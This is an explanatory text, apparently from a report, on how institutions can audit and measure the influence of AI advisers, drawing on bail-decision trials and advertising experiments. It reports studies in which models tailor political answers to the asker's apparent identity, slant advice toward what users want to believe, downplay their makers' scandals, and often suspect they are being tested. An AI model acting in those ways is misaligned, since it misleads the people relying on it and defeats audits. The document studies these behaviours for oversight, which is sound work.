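Tests that change one feature at a time can miss large effects that appear only when features are combined. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether a misleading note could turn a language model away from a correct answer. A hesitant note from another participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate from 0.9% to 6.6%. When the note was assertive and came from the session's organiser, the error rate was 49.9%. Adding a false justification and placing the note before the question raised it to 90.0%. The experiment covered one model in one language, so other advisers may be harder to mislead. But an office that tests only a hesitant note could badly underestimate the effect of a confident letter from a senior doctor.

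The auditor should also measure the output that staff act on. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer's reliability about 0.1 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when the label named them as its source, but they corrected every wrong answer under either label. A shift like that in ratings would make no difference to benefits officers who saw only the final recommendation.

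### Who seems to be asking

An adviser's political lean can depend on the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the same questions, changing only the asker's stated identity, and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, they calculated how often a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats.

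| Stated identity | Closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Describing the asker neutrally as an academic auditor changed no model's figure by more than 5 points. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely asker of an unlabelled question, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit an imagined researcher. They accept that models do lean left under the usual test conditions, and that a model's account of what an asker wants may not reflect what drives its answers. However, a single figure can't describe a model whose result can move from 70% to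 14%.

Neutral questions could miss flattery in a benefits office, where officers may tell the chatbot which way they are leaning. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that models' answers to political questionnaires depend more on the prompt than on the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested, so test questions should resemble real use as closely as possible.

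Testers can question an adviser through the accounts people already use. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory differed only by chance, so the researchers used that difference to measure ordinary variation. The difference in partisan slant between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this ordinary variation. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

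These preliminary results show a small effect, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which a reader would struggle to notice. Only two of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. An office whose chatbot remembers its users has, in effect, a slightly different adviser for each officer, so an auditor with a new account would be testing a version that no officer uses.

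### How far the advice follows the facts

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than its user. Its goals are to be accurate and to make the user feel that things are going well for her, so it slants its advice towards what she would like to believe. A sophisticated user can correct for the predictable part of this slant but still learns less, because the advice responds less to the facts. In Conlon and Schwardmann's simpler model, by contrast, flattery doesn't distort choices on average.

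An auditor would like to know how much the advice changes when the facts change. This is difficult to test for a question such as whether regulation protects competition, because nobody can change the true answer and ask again. Egorov and Sonin show that the auditor can infer this sensitivity by varying the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently of each other.

A simplified model, with different equations from theirs, shows how this could work. Suppose an adviser rates the severity of a claimant's condition from 0 to 100. Let $\theta$ be the rating that the facts support, $b$ the rating the officer would like to be true, and $\mu$ the rating she believes before asking. The advice is

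$$m = \alpha\theta + \beta b + \gamma\mu.$$

If all three rose by 10 points, the distances between them would not change, so an adviser that responds only to those distances would raise its own rating by 10. Therefore $\alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$. The auditor can find $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by changing what the officer writes, and then calculate $\alpha$, the responsiveness to the facts, without altering the file.

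For example, suppose the advice rises by 3 points when the officer's preferred rating rises by 10, and falls by 1 point when her stated belief rises by 10. Then $\beta$ is 0.3, $\gamma$ is −0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, so a 10-point change in the facts would move the advice by 8 points. The negative $\gamma$ makes sense if an officer needs less encouragement when she already believes what she wants to believe.

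If the facts support a rating of 40, an officer who wants 60 and believes 60 is correct gets advice of 44, while one who wants 60 but believes 40 is correct gets 46. This matches Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that distortion is smaller when preferences and beliefs coincide than when they diverge. An auditor who always changed preference and belief together, as in "I'm sympathetic and I think he qualifies", would miss this difference.

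The calculation assumes that the three weights add up to 1. If the chatbot also pulled every rating towards a safe middle value, they would add up to less than 1, and the auditor would overestimate how much the chatbot responds to the facts. For most claims, a benefits office can test this more simply by editing the claim file, for example by replacing a report of mild arthritis with one of severe arthritis, and seeing how far the advice moves. The indirect method is more useful for policy advice, where there is no such file to edit.

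### The same old claims for every new version

To find out whether an adviser's tilt is changing, an office needs to put the same claims to each version. It could keep a fixed set of old cases and run them through every update before officers see it. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2026 that members of Congress and others worry about AI models degrading over time.

Suppose the set contains 2,000 claims. The current version recommends approving 1,220 of them, or 61%, and the new version 1,260, or 63%. Seventy recommendations change from refusal to approval and 30 change the other way. Only these 100 claims affect the difference between the versions, and the standard error of the net change is about √100, or 10 claims. The increase of 40 claims is four standard errors. In percentage points, the increase is 2, with a standard error of 0.5. If the office had given each version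 a different random set of 2,000 claims, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points, and the office could easily have missed the change.

The best claims to use would be those that officers decided before the adviser arrived. The adviser can't have influenced those decisions, so they also provide a reference for its overall tilt. The office would have to remove claims to which a new law applies, and keep the set away from the supplier, which might otherwise train the next version on it. The office should also add recent claims each year, since a set from 2024 might contain few examples of a condition that has since become common.

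The office needs to keep the procedure fixed as well as the claims. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents research in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed the same 63 United Nations documents in four ways. An analyst working with a customised version of GPT-4 arrived at 12 themes. An automated script that sent each document to a GPT model produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine using criteria they had written themselves. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods. If an office changed the model and the script at once, it couldn't tell which had changed the results.

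### When suppliers disagree

An institution can use the same cases to compare suppliers. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models identical instructions for scoring 91 model policies on five dimensions, including national security, civil rights and competition. They then checked the pattern on 883 further documents.

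One document was a Biden-era rule on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. ChatGPT and Claude picked out its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok treated it mainly as an export control. Grok gave more than 80% of the total weight to a single dimension over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise several goals in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok.

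This doesn't show that ChatGPT and Claude were right. A model that finds five purposes in every law could be thorough or could be padding its answer. Carvão and colleagues warn against treating any supplier as the baseline, partly because an update could change its behaviour. If one supplier recommends approving 64% of a fixed set of claims and another recommends 60%, the office learns that switching would change the share recommended for approval by 4 percentage points, but not which supplier is biased.

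Models from different suppliers can agree without being neutral. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to fictional voters with left-leaning views. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could access. An office that compared only those five models would have found agreement and could have mistaken it for neutrality.

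Sometimes equal treatment can serve as the reference. For example, an AI system should handle its own maker's scandals the same way it handles other companies'. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some systems downplay controversies involving their creators, though its main analysis found no significant effect for Google's or Alibaba's. This comparison did not require deciding how harsh an answer about a scandal should be. Equal treatment is less useful for deciding how generous a benefits office should be to everybody. For that, the office could ask several experienced officers to decide the claims without seeing any advice, but this would measure tilt relative to those officers, who may themselves be too strict.

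### From tilt to decisions

Even an accurate measure of tilt doesn't show how much the adviser changes decisions, because officers may ignore it. For a given set of claims,

$$\text{change in approval rate} = \text{tilt} \times \text{uptake}.$$

When the adviser favours approval in 10 more cases per 100 than officers would approve unaided, approvals rise by 5 percentage points if half of that difference carries over into officers' decisions, and not at all if none does. An adviser can have little influence even when it argues its case well. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots left donations unchanged, although they gave more facts than the human advisers and justified their recommendations more often.

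Uptake also depends on which claims the tilt affects. Suppose two advisers each recommend 10 extra approvals per 100 claims. The first recommends them for claimants who plainly earn too much, and officers follow 1 of the 10 recommendations. The second recommends them for borderline claims, and officers follow 8. The approval rate rises by 1 percentage point with the first adviser and by 8 with the second, although an audit of their recommendations would find the same tilt in both.

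An office's decisions could therefore drift even if its adviser passes every test. Suppose the adviser's tilt stays at 10 points for five years while uptake grows from almost nothing to 60%, as officers come to trust it. The approval rate would rise from 60% to 66%, but the adviser would give the same answers to the fixed set of claims in the last year as in the first.

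## Withholding advice at random to measure its effect

An AI adviser can give the same answers for five years while officers come to follow it more often, so an office needs to measure its decisions as well as the advice. One way is to withhold the advice on randomly chosen claims and compare the decisions on those claims with decisions on the rest.

### Silent running and holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of cases or staff that gets no advice. Silent running means recording the adviser's recommendation without showing it to the decision-maker.

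Withholding some recommendations at random solves the problem with agreement rates, because the office can also count how often officers match recommendations they don't see. In the earlier example of two offices with the same 92% agreement rate, officers would match 90% of the unseen recommendations in one office and 60% in the other.

An office can also run the adviser for a few months before launch without showing officers its advice. It then has recommendations and unaided decisions for the same claims, which reveal the adviser's initial tilt and the officers' original standard. This costs little, and nobody loses a tool they were used to. But the record goes out of date as claims and laws change, so the office still needs a holdout after launch.

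### Bail decisions in Dane County

The best-documented holdout comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court. The county wanted to try the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

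In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbers, so the assignment was effectively random. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

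The first year produced 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including the hidden ones. Their counts give these percentages:

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
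| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. But the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it (standard error 2.0). The judge demanded cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, and these changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate hid them. In the model that Raji and Liu use, this judge deferred to the PSA in about 19% of disagreements (5.6 out of 30.1).

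Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions. They couldn't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let them estimate how much the PSA changed the number of errors, though not the total number. Suppose 70 of every 100 people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of those 70 without the PSA and to 57 with it, then 15 people per hundred face cash bail needlessly without it and 13 with it. The difference is still 2 if the true figure is 80, as long as it is the same in both groups. They found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

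In the final report on the full trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. When the PSA was available, the prosecution and defence had it too, so their arguments may have caused some of the shift.

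However, Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They suspect that the PSA predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of people. A court that monitored only crime and attendance would therefore have seen no sign that the PSA was influencing its decisions.

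The holdout ended with the trial. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. After that date, the county had no randomly chosen cases without the PSA to use as a comparison when checking whether the PSA's influence was growing.

### When advice on one case affects the next

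Imai and colleagues assumed that showing the judge the PSA in one case didn't affect decisions in others. They tested whether the judge's decisions on one hearing date depended on how many people had received a PSA on the previous one. Over 274 hearing dates, they found no sign that they did (p = 0.71).

The test was weak, as they acknowledge. In their simulations, it had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if going from no PSAs to all PSAs on the previous date multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. An effect that large would raise the rate of cash bail from 25% to about 48%.

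Raji and Liu argue that the test would miss gradual influence even with far more data. A single judge made all the decisions and saw the PSA in about half of them, so the judge's average exposure soon settled near 50%. The test can detect a difference between days that follow many PSAs and days that follow few, but any change in the judge's habits from seeing the PSA in half of all cases would have been present on both kinds of day.

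This is a problem for any trial that randomises single cases. Raji and Liu give an example with two identical judges who follow a tool more readily the more often they see it. To apply it to benefits officers, suppose the adviser recommends approving 10 more claims per hundred than officers would approve on their own. When an officer's decision would differ from the advice, she gives way with probability

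$$J = 0.2 + 0.4 \times (\text{share of her earlier claims that came with advice}).$$

| Trial | Earlier claims with advice | $J$ when she sees advice | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each officer sees advice on half her claims | 50% | 0.4 | 4 points |
| One officer always sees advice, the other never does | 100% for the advised officer | 0.6 | 6 points |

If the office introduced the adviser for everyone, the effect would be 6 points, so the trial that randomised claims would have missed a third of it. The error would be larger if officers ignored an adviser until it appeared in more than 60% of their claims and followed it completely after that. A trial that showed advice on half the claims would then find no effect, but a full launch would raise approvals by 10 points.

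Randomising cases can also exaggerate the effect. If officers can respond to only so many warnings, they may take each one seriously when half are hidden and start ignoring them when every warning appears.

Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how often each judge saw the PSA changed the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but barely changed it for white men. The judges' reactions came from Raji and Liu's own model, and the data included only 154 non-white women. The simulation therefore shows that the choice of design could matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish how real judges adapt.

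Wang and Baiocchi found that 52 of the 274 trials they reviewed still randomised single decisions. Their habituation model suggests that a small holdout underestimates the long-run effect by less, because officers still see advice on nearly all their claims. Suppose seeing advice raises agreement by 5 points at once and by another 15 after full exposure, for a true long-run effect of 20 points. A trial that hid half the advice would measure 5 + 0.5 × 15, or 12.5 points, while one that hid 5% would measure 19.25.

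That calculation assumes that earlier advice has no effect on claims decided without advice. If officers have absorbed the adviser's standard, the result will be wrong even with a tiny holdout.

Earlier advice can also affect a holdout through the claimant's file, since the file for a renewal contains the previous decision. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties that randomised by defendant, so a person whose judge didn't receive the PSA at one arrest wouldn't have it at later arrests either. A benefits office should similarly randomise by claimant. The Utah judges could still learn from the PSAs they saw for other people, though.

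### A 5% holdout in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office hides the advice on a random 5% of its claims from the first day. In a year it decides 600 claims without advice and 11,400 with it. The standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{600} + \frac{0.6545 \times 0.3455}{11{,}400}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or 2.05 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from the 600 claims without advice.

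If officers return to their old standard whenever advice is withheld, the gap between the groups will equal the adviser's full influence. The gap divided by its standard error is called $z$, and a $z$ above 2 would be unusual if there were no real difference.

| Year | Adviser's average addition to the approval rate | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 points | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.85 points | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.05 points | 1.5 |
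| 4 | 4.25 points | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5.45 points | 2.7 |

By year five, the office could probably detect the adviser's influence from the holdout. Drift is harder to establish because the office has to show that the gap between decisions made with and without advice has grown. The gap grows by 4.8 points between the first and fifth years, but the standard error of that growth is about 2.9 points (2.05 × √2), so $z$ is only 1.7. The office might need a larger holdout to be confident that the influence was increasing.

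Suppose that officers have absorbed 4 of the 5.45 points, as in the earlier example. The gap is then only 1.45 points, with $z$ about 0.7, and could easily be due to chance. A manager might conclude that the adviser had little influence, although it caused about 645 extra approvals that year.

A larger holdout wouldn't solve this. If the office withheld advice on half its claims for a year, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, still too large to detect 1.45 points reliably. Even with unlimited claims, the office would find only the 1.45 points, because the other 4 points also affect claims decided without advice.

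The office therefore has to set up an unexposed baseline before everyone has used the adviser. If it has missed that chance, it could randomly assign new recruits to work with or without the adviser. Both groups would gain experience at the same pace, so the office could compare them fairly after a few years. But experienced colleagues would train both groups using standards that the adviser may already have changed, and the comparison would miss any influence passed on through that training. The office would also learn little about how the veterans had changed.

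### Staggering when staff start and stop

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that they call a stepped double wedge. Some staff always have the advice, some never do, some start using it at staggered times, and others have it at first and lose it at staggered times. The benefits office has 20 officers, so it could randomly assign two to each of these schedules:

| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
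|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advised | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never advised | – | – | – | – | – |
| Start in year 2 | – | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Start in year 3 | – | – | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Start in year 4 | – | – | – | Advice | Advice |
| Start in year 5 | – | – | – | – | Advice |
| Stop in year 2 | Advice | – | – | – | – |
| Stop in year 3 | Advice | Advice | – | – | – |
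| Stop in year 4 | Advice | Advice | Advice | – | – |
| Stop in year 5 | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | – |

The software can store each officer's schedule under her staff number and show or hide the advice automatically. All the comparisons are between officers working at the same time, so a recession or a new law affects both sides. With the approval rates from the earlier example, the comparisons in year five would be:

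| Effect | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Always advised minus never advised | 65.45 − 60 = 5.45 points |
| Immediate | Just started minus never advised | 60.45 − 60 = 0.45 points |
| Habituation | Always advised minus just started | 65.45 − 60.45 = 5 points |
| Carry-over | Just stopped minus never advised | 64 − 60 = 4 points |

Three of the four comparisons use the officers who have never had advice. For a five-step trial, Wang and Baiocchi's formula for dividing the staff makes this group the largest, at about three officers in 20.

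Wang and Baiocchi's time steps are single decisions, but an officer who starts getting advice in January will be quite used to the adviser by March. The office should therefore measure the immediate effect using only an officer's first few weeks of advice, and the carry-over effect using the first few weeks after an officer loses it. Two officers decide only about 100 claims in a month, and the standard error of their approval rate is nearly 5 points, so an office this small couldn't measure an immediate effect of 0.45 points.

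The total effect also becomes harder to measure as the trial goes on. In year three, six officers have had advice from the start, including four who will lose it later, and six have never had it. By year five, there are only two of each. An office that mainly wants to measure the total effect after five years would do better to give half its officers advice throughout and the other half none. Wang and Baiocchi agree that this simpler design is more efficient for measuring the total effect, but it can't separate the other three effects.

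Their simulations compared how accurately each design estimated the total effect on correct decisions when staff were developing automation bias. If full exposure raised agreement by 20 points, the full double-wedge design was more accurate than randomising single decisions once there were about 175 decision-makers. If the rise was only 5 points, it needed about 3,700. With fewer people, its estimates varied so much by chance that randomising single decisions, though biased, came closer to the true effect on average. A large benefits agency could run such a trial, but the imaginary office would have to use fewer groups.

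### Google's advertising experiments

Google has used similar methods to study whether people who see many poor advertisements gradually stop clicking on them. A company can easily measure how a new advertising system immediately affects clicks, but slow changes in users' habits are much smaller, and seasonal changes or other software updates can hide them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models, and made progress by changing the experiments instead.

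Two random groups of users first saw different advertisements for several months, then both saw the same ones. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had seen earlier. This method worked well but produced a result only at the end.

To track how long-term users of the new system changed over time, the researchers chose a new comparison group every day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old system. Each group saw the new system for that day only, so its members had little experience of it. They saw the same kind of advertisements as the long-term users did that day, so the difference between the two groups showed how much the long-term users had changed. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, that difference is the habituation effect.

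Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, in roughly the same kind of curve as Wang and Baiocchi's habituation model. The typical study lasted about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that good advertisements made people more willing to click later and bad ones made them less willing. Google then cut advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years, although a short experiment might have suggested that more advertisements would bring in more money.

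Short experiments can be misleading for other products too. According to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, making a search engine worse increases searches at first, because people have to try again, but later it drives them away.

A benefits office could copy the first of Google's methods by hiding the advice from everyone for a month and comparing officers who had always had it with officers who never had. If each group decided 500 claims, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so the office would probably have to repeat the comparison over several years to detect a carry-over effect of 4 points. The daily groups would be harder to copy, because Google had so many users that hardly anyone saw the new system often. If an office had ten unadvised officers and gave one of them advice each day, each would use the adviser every two weeks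 and soon be familiar with it.

### Objections to holdouts

Claimants might reasonably complain that a random number decided whether their officer had advice. In year five, if officers had absorbed nothing from the adviser, the 600 claims in the holdout would produce about 33 fewer approvals than with advice. Whether this is unfair depends on whether those 33 people qualify, which the office may be unable to tell. If the adviser is too generous, the mistakes are among the claims decided with advice. As long as nobody knows whether the advice improves decisions, withholding it doesn't clearly disadvantage anyone. In Dane County, the researchers found neither benefit nor harm from the PSA.

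The complaint is stronger if the office has good evidence that the adviser catches real mistakes, such as overlooked medical reports. In that case, a second officer could use the adviser to review refusals in the holdout after the first officer has recorded her decision. The claimant would get the benefit of the advice, and the office would still have an unaided decision to measure. The reviewer shouldn't tell the first officer what the adviser recommended, because that exposure could influence her later decisions.

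Withholding advice from some officers can give misleading results in a small office, because some officers approve claims more readily than others. Withholding it on some claims instead avoids this problem, since every officer decides claims both with and without advice. Suppose officers' personal approval rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With two officers in each group, a year's comparison would have a standard error of about 5.4 points, about as large as the 5.45-point effect being measured. The office would need about eight officers in each group for an effect of that size to reach two standard errors.

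If the office recorded each officer's approval rate for a year before launch, it could compare how much each group had changed. Three officers in each group would then be enough if the personal differences between officers stayed constant. Those differences might not stay constant for five years, so it would be safer for several offices to join one trial. The organisers could assign whole offices to have the adviser or not, which would also stop advised officers from influencing unadvised colleagues in the same office. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning staff in groups when they are likely to affect each other's decisions.

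Suppliers may also update the adviser during a trial. Comparing officers who have always had it with officers who never have would still be valid, but would measure the combined influence of all the versions. The office could ask the supplier to keep one version for the whole trial, though few suppliers are likely to agree to five years. Otherwise, it could keep running the old version for a few months without showing officers its advice, and count the claims on which the old and new versions disagree. If there are very few, it could treat the two versions as the same adviser, but if there are many, it should analyse the periods before and after the update separately.

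General chatbots are harder to withhold, since an officer can open one on her phone. Suppose 40% of the officers in a holdout secretly use the same chatbot as everyone else, and it affects them just as much. A true influence of 5.45 points would then appear as a gap of 3.27 points. The office could divide that gap by 0.6 to recover the true influence, but it would need to know what share of the holdout was using the chatbot, and few officers would admit to breaking the rules.

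Silent running is also awkward with a chatbot, which produces no reply to record until somebody asks a question. The office could automatically send a standard question about every claim and store the answer, but the officer might have worded her question differently and received a different reply.

Alternatively, the office could leave the chatbot on and randomise something it controls. For example, the chatbot could show its summary before the file on a random half of the claims and after it on the rest, or the office could switch at random between two suppliers. This would compare the effects of the two arrangements. It wouldn't show how officers would decide without a chatbot, but it could show whether the choice of supplier was affecting the approval rate.

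Finally, some decisions happen only once. A minister deciding whether to raise the retirement age has no group of similar decisions to divide at random. Her department could instead ask two teams to write separate briefings on each major question, and toss a coin to decide which team gets a chatbot. After 40 questions, it might find that teams with a chatbot recommended new regulation more often. It still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had changed the decision on the retirement age, and the experiment would miss any influence from chatbots the minister consulted herself.

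## Learning from sudden changes in the advisory tool

Although few institutions have withheld advice at random, many have had a sudden change in their AI adviser or in how it is used. For example, a supplier releases a new version, a manager moves a cut-off, a legislature tells officials how to use a score, or a fault corrupts the output. If the change affects only some cases, an investigator can sometimes treat it as a natural experiment. The main condition is that nothing else changed for those cases at the same time.

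### Before-and-after and cut-off comparisons

Suppose the benefits office's adviser estimates each claimant's risk of being ineligible and recommends approval below 20%. On 1 March, managers raise the cut-off to 40%. For claimants with estimates between 20% and 40%, the advice changes from "refuse" to "approve", and everyone else gets the same advice as before. An investigator compares the three months before the change with the three months after it:

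| Estimated risk | Advice | Claims in each period | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | Changes to "approve" | 900 | 30% | 38% |
| All others | Unchanged | 2,100 | 73% | 74% |

Approvals rose by 8 points where the new cut-off changed the advice, and by 1 point where the advice stayed the same, perhaps because a local factory had closed. If the closure raised approvals by the same amount in both groups, the new cut-off caused 7 of the 8 points, and a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The standard error is about 2.6 points, so the 7-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

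The calculation assumes that, without the new cut-off, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can prove this, but the investigator can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months, and whether the number or type of claims jumped on 1 March. The assumption would fail if managers had announced the cut-off in a memo urging officers to be generous with doubtful claims. The memo would affect the same claims from the same day, so the investigator couldn't separate the memo's effect from the adviser's.

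Slow causes such as retirements and an ageing population hardly affect a comparison of one three-month period with the next. A trend of 0.1 points a month adds only 0.3 points to the difference between them.

The investigator could also compare claims just below and just above the new cut-off, a method called a regression discontinuity design. A claimant with an estimated risk of 39% is almost the same as one with 41%, but only the first gets a recommendation to approve. The comparison can mislead if something else changes at 40%, for example if the office sends all claims above that level to stricter, more senior officers. With records from before March, the investigator could measure the gap that already existed at 40% and subtract it.

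### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviewed the defendant, filled in a risk checklist and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The checklist gave a score from 0 to 24, but the judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

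The legislature was asking for a large change. According to Albright, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail (release without a payment) in only 32% of cases before the law.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared release rates before and after the law. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge released 37% of these defendants without a secured money bond, but some judges released hardly any this way and others more than 70%.

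The rise around June 2011 is fairly good evidence that the law had an effect. It is harder to say why the effect disappeared, because many other things can change in two years. A natural explanation is that judges returned to their old habits, but a different tool may have contributed to the later figures, since Kentucky used one fixed version of its checklist only until the end of June 2013.

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction. High-risk defendants served as the comparison group, because the law gave judges no recommendation for them. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose 15 percentage points relative to that group, from a starting rate of 31%.

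The law was about 150 pages long, and some of its other provisions could have distorted this result. For instance, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of people reaching a judge, so Albright excluded those offences. The law's requirement that judges consider risk levels was harder to deal with. If some judges had previously ignored the levels, both the prediction and the recommendation were new to them in June 2011.

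To deal with this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above two cut-offs in the score. Judges were more likely to grant lenient bail just below each one:

| Cut-off | What changes just below it | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | "High" becomes "moderate"; after the law, judges also get a lenient recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
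| 6 points | "Moderate" becomes "low" | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The recommendation accounts for only part of the 12.7-point gap at the upper cut-off. The "high" label could also make a judge stricter, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16% got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

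The lower cut-off helps to show how widely judges were already using the risk levels before the law. The recommendation is the same on both sides of this cut-off, so any gap between the two sides should come from the label. The gap before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges had already considered the levels in about 80% of cases. The law therefore added the remaining fifth of the label's effect at the same time as it introduced the recommendation.

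Let $L$ be the label's full effect at the upper cut-off and $F$ the effect of the extra felony convictions, both in percentage points. Before the law,

$$0.8L + F = 6.5.$$

A felony record shouldn't make judges more lenient, so $F$ is at least 0 and $L$ is at most about 8.1. The recommendation's own effect is

$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L,$$

which lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is an increase of roughly 30–40% in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off.

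This range doesn't allow for chance variation, which could be considerable. The data from before the law cover less than three months, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points was not statistically significant. Another of Albright's tests, limited to people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, is more reassuring. A judge could see that these people were low risk without hearing the label, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

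Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say she followed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges deferring to the legislature, which wrote the recommendation into law. A benefits officer might give less weight to a suggestion from a software supplier.

### Why the Kentucky findings are compatible

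Lenient bail can rise by 15 points while releases rise by only four, because many defendants can pay money bail. If a judge stops requiring them to pay, her decision has changed, but they would have been released anyway. There must have been many such people, since 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were being released when judges initially granted lenient bail to only about 31%.

The two studies also use different baselines. Stevenson and Doleac compare the result with full compliance, which makes the law's effect look small, while Albright compares it with what judges did before, which makes the recommendation's effect look large. If the share of these cases in which judges granted lenient bail rose from 31% to 46%, judges were still rejecting the recommendation more than half the time, but it had changed about one decision in seven.

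Finally, Albright's main estimates average the two years after the law, and an average can hide a shrinking effect. An office that used such an average to predict the effect of advice five years later could be badly wrong.

An effect can fade much faster than it did in Kentucky. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk scores overnight on 14 January 2013. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 percent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

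The start date made this a good natural experiment. According to the 2018 version by Sloan and colleagues, the county hadn't announced the date to the public, so people couldn't time their arrests to get a score. The date also wasn't 1 January, when other new policies often begin. The number of people booked into jail didn't jump that day. Only two of 21 checks for sudden changes in defendants' characteristics found statistically significant differences, and both were tiny.

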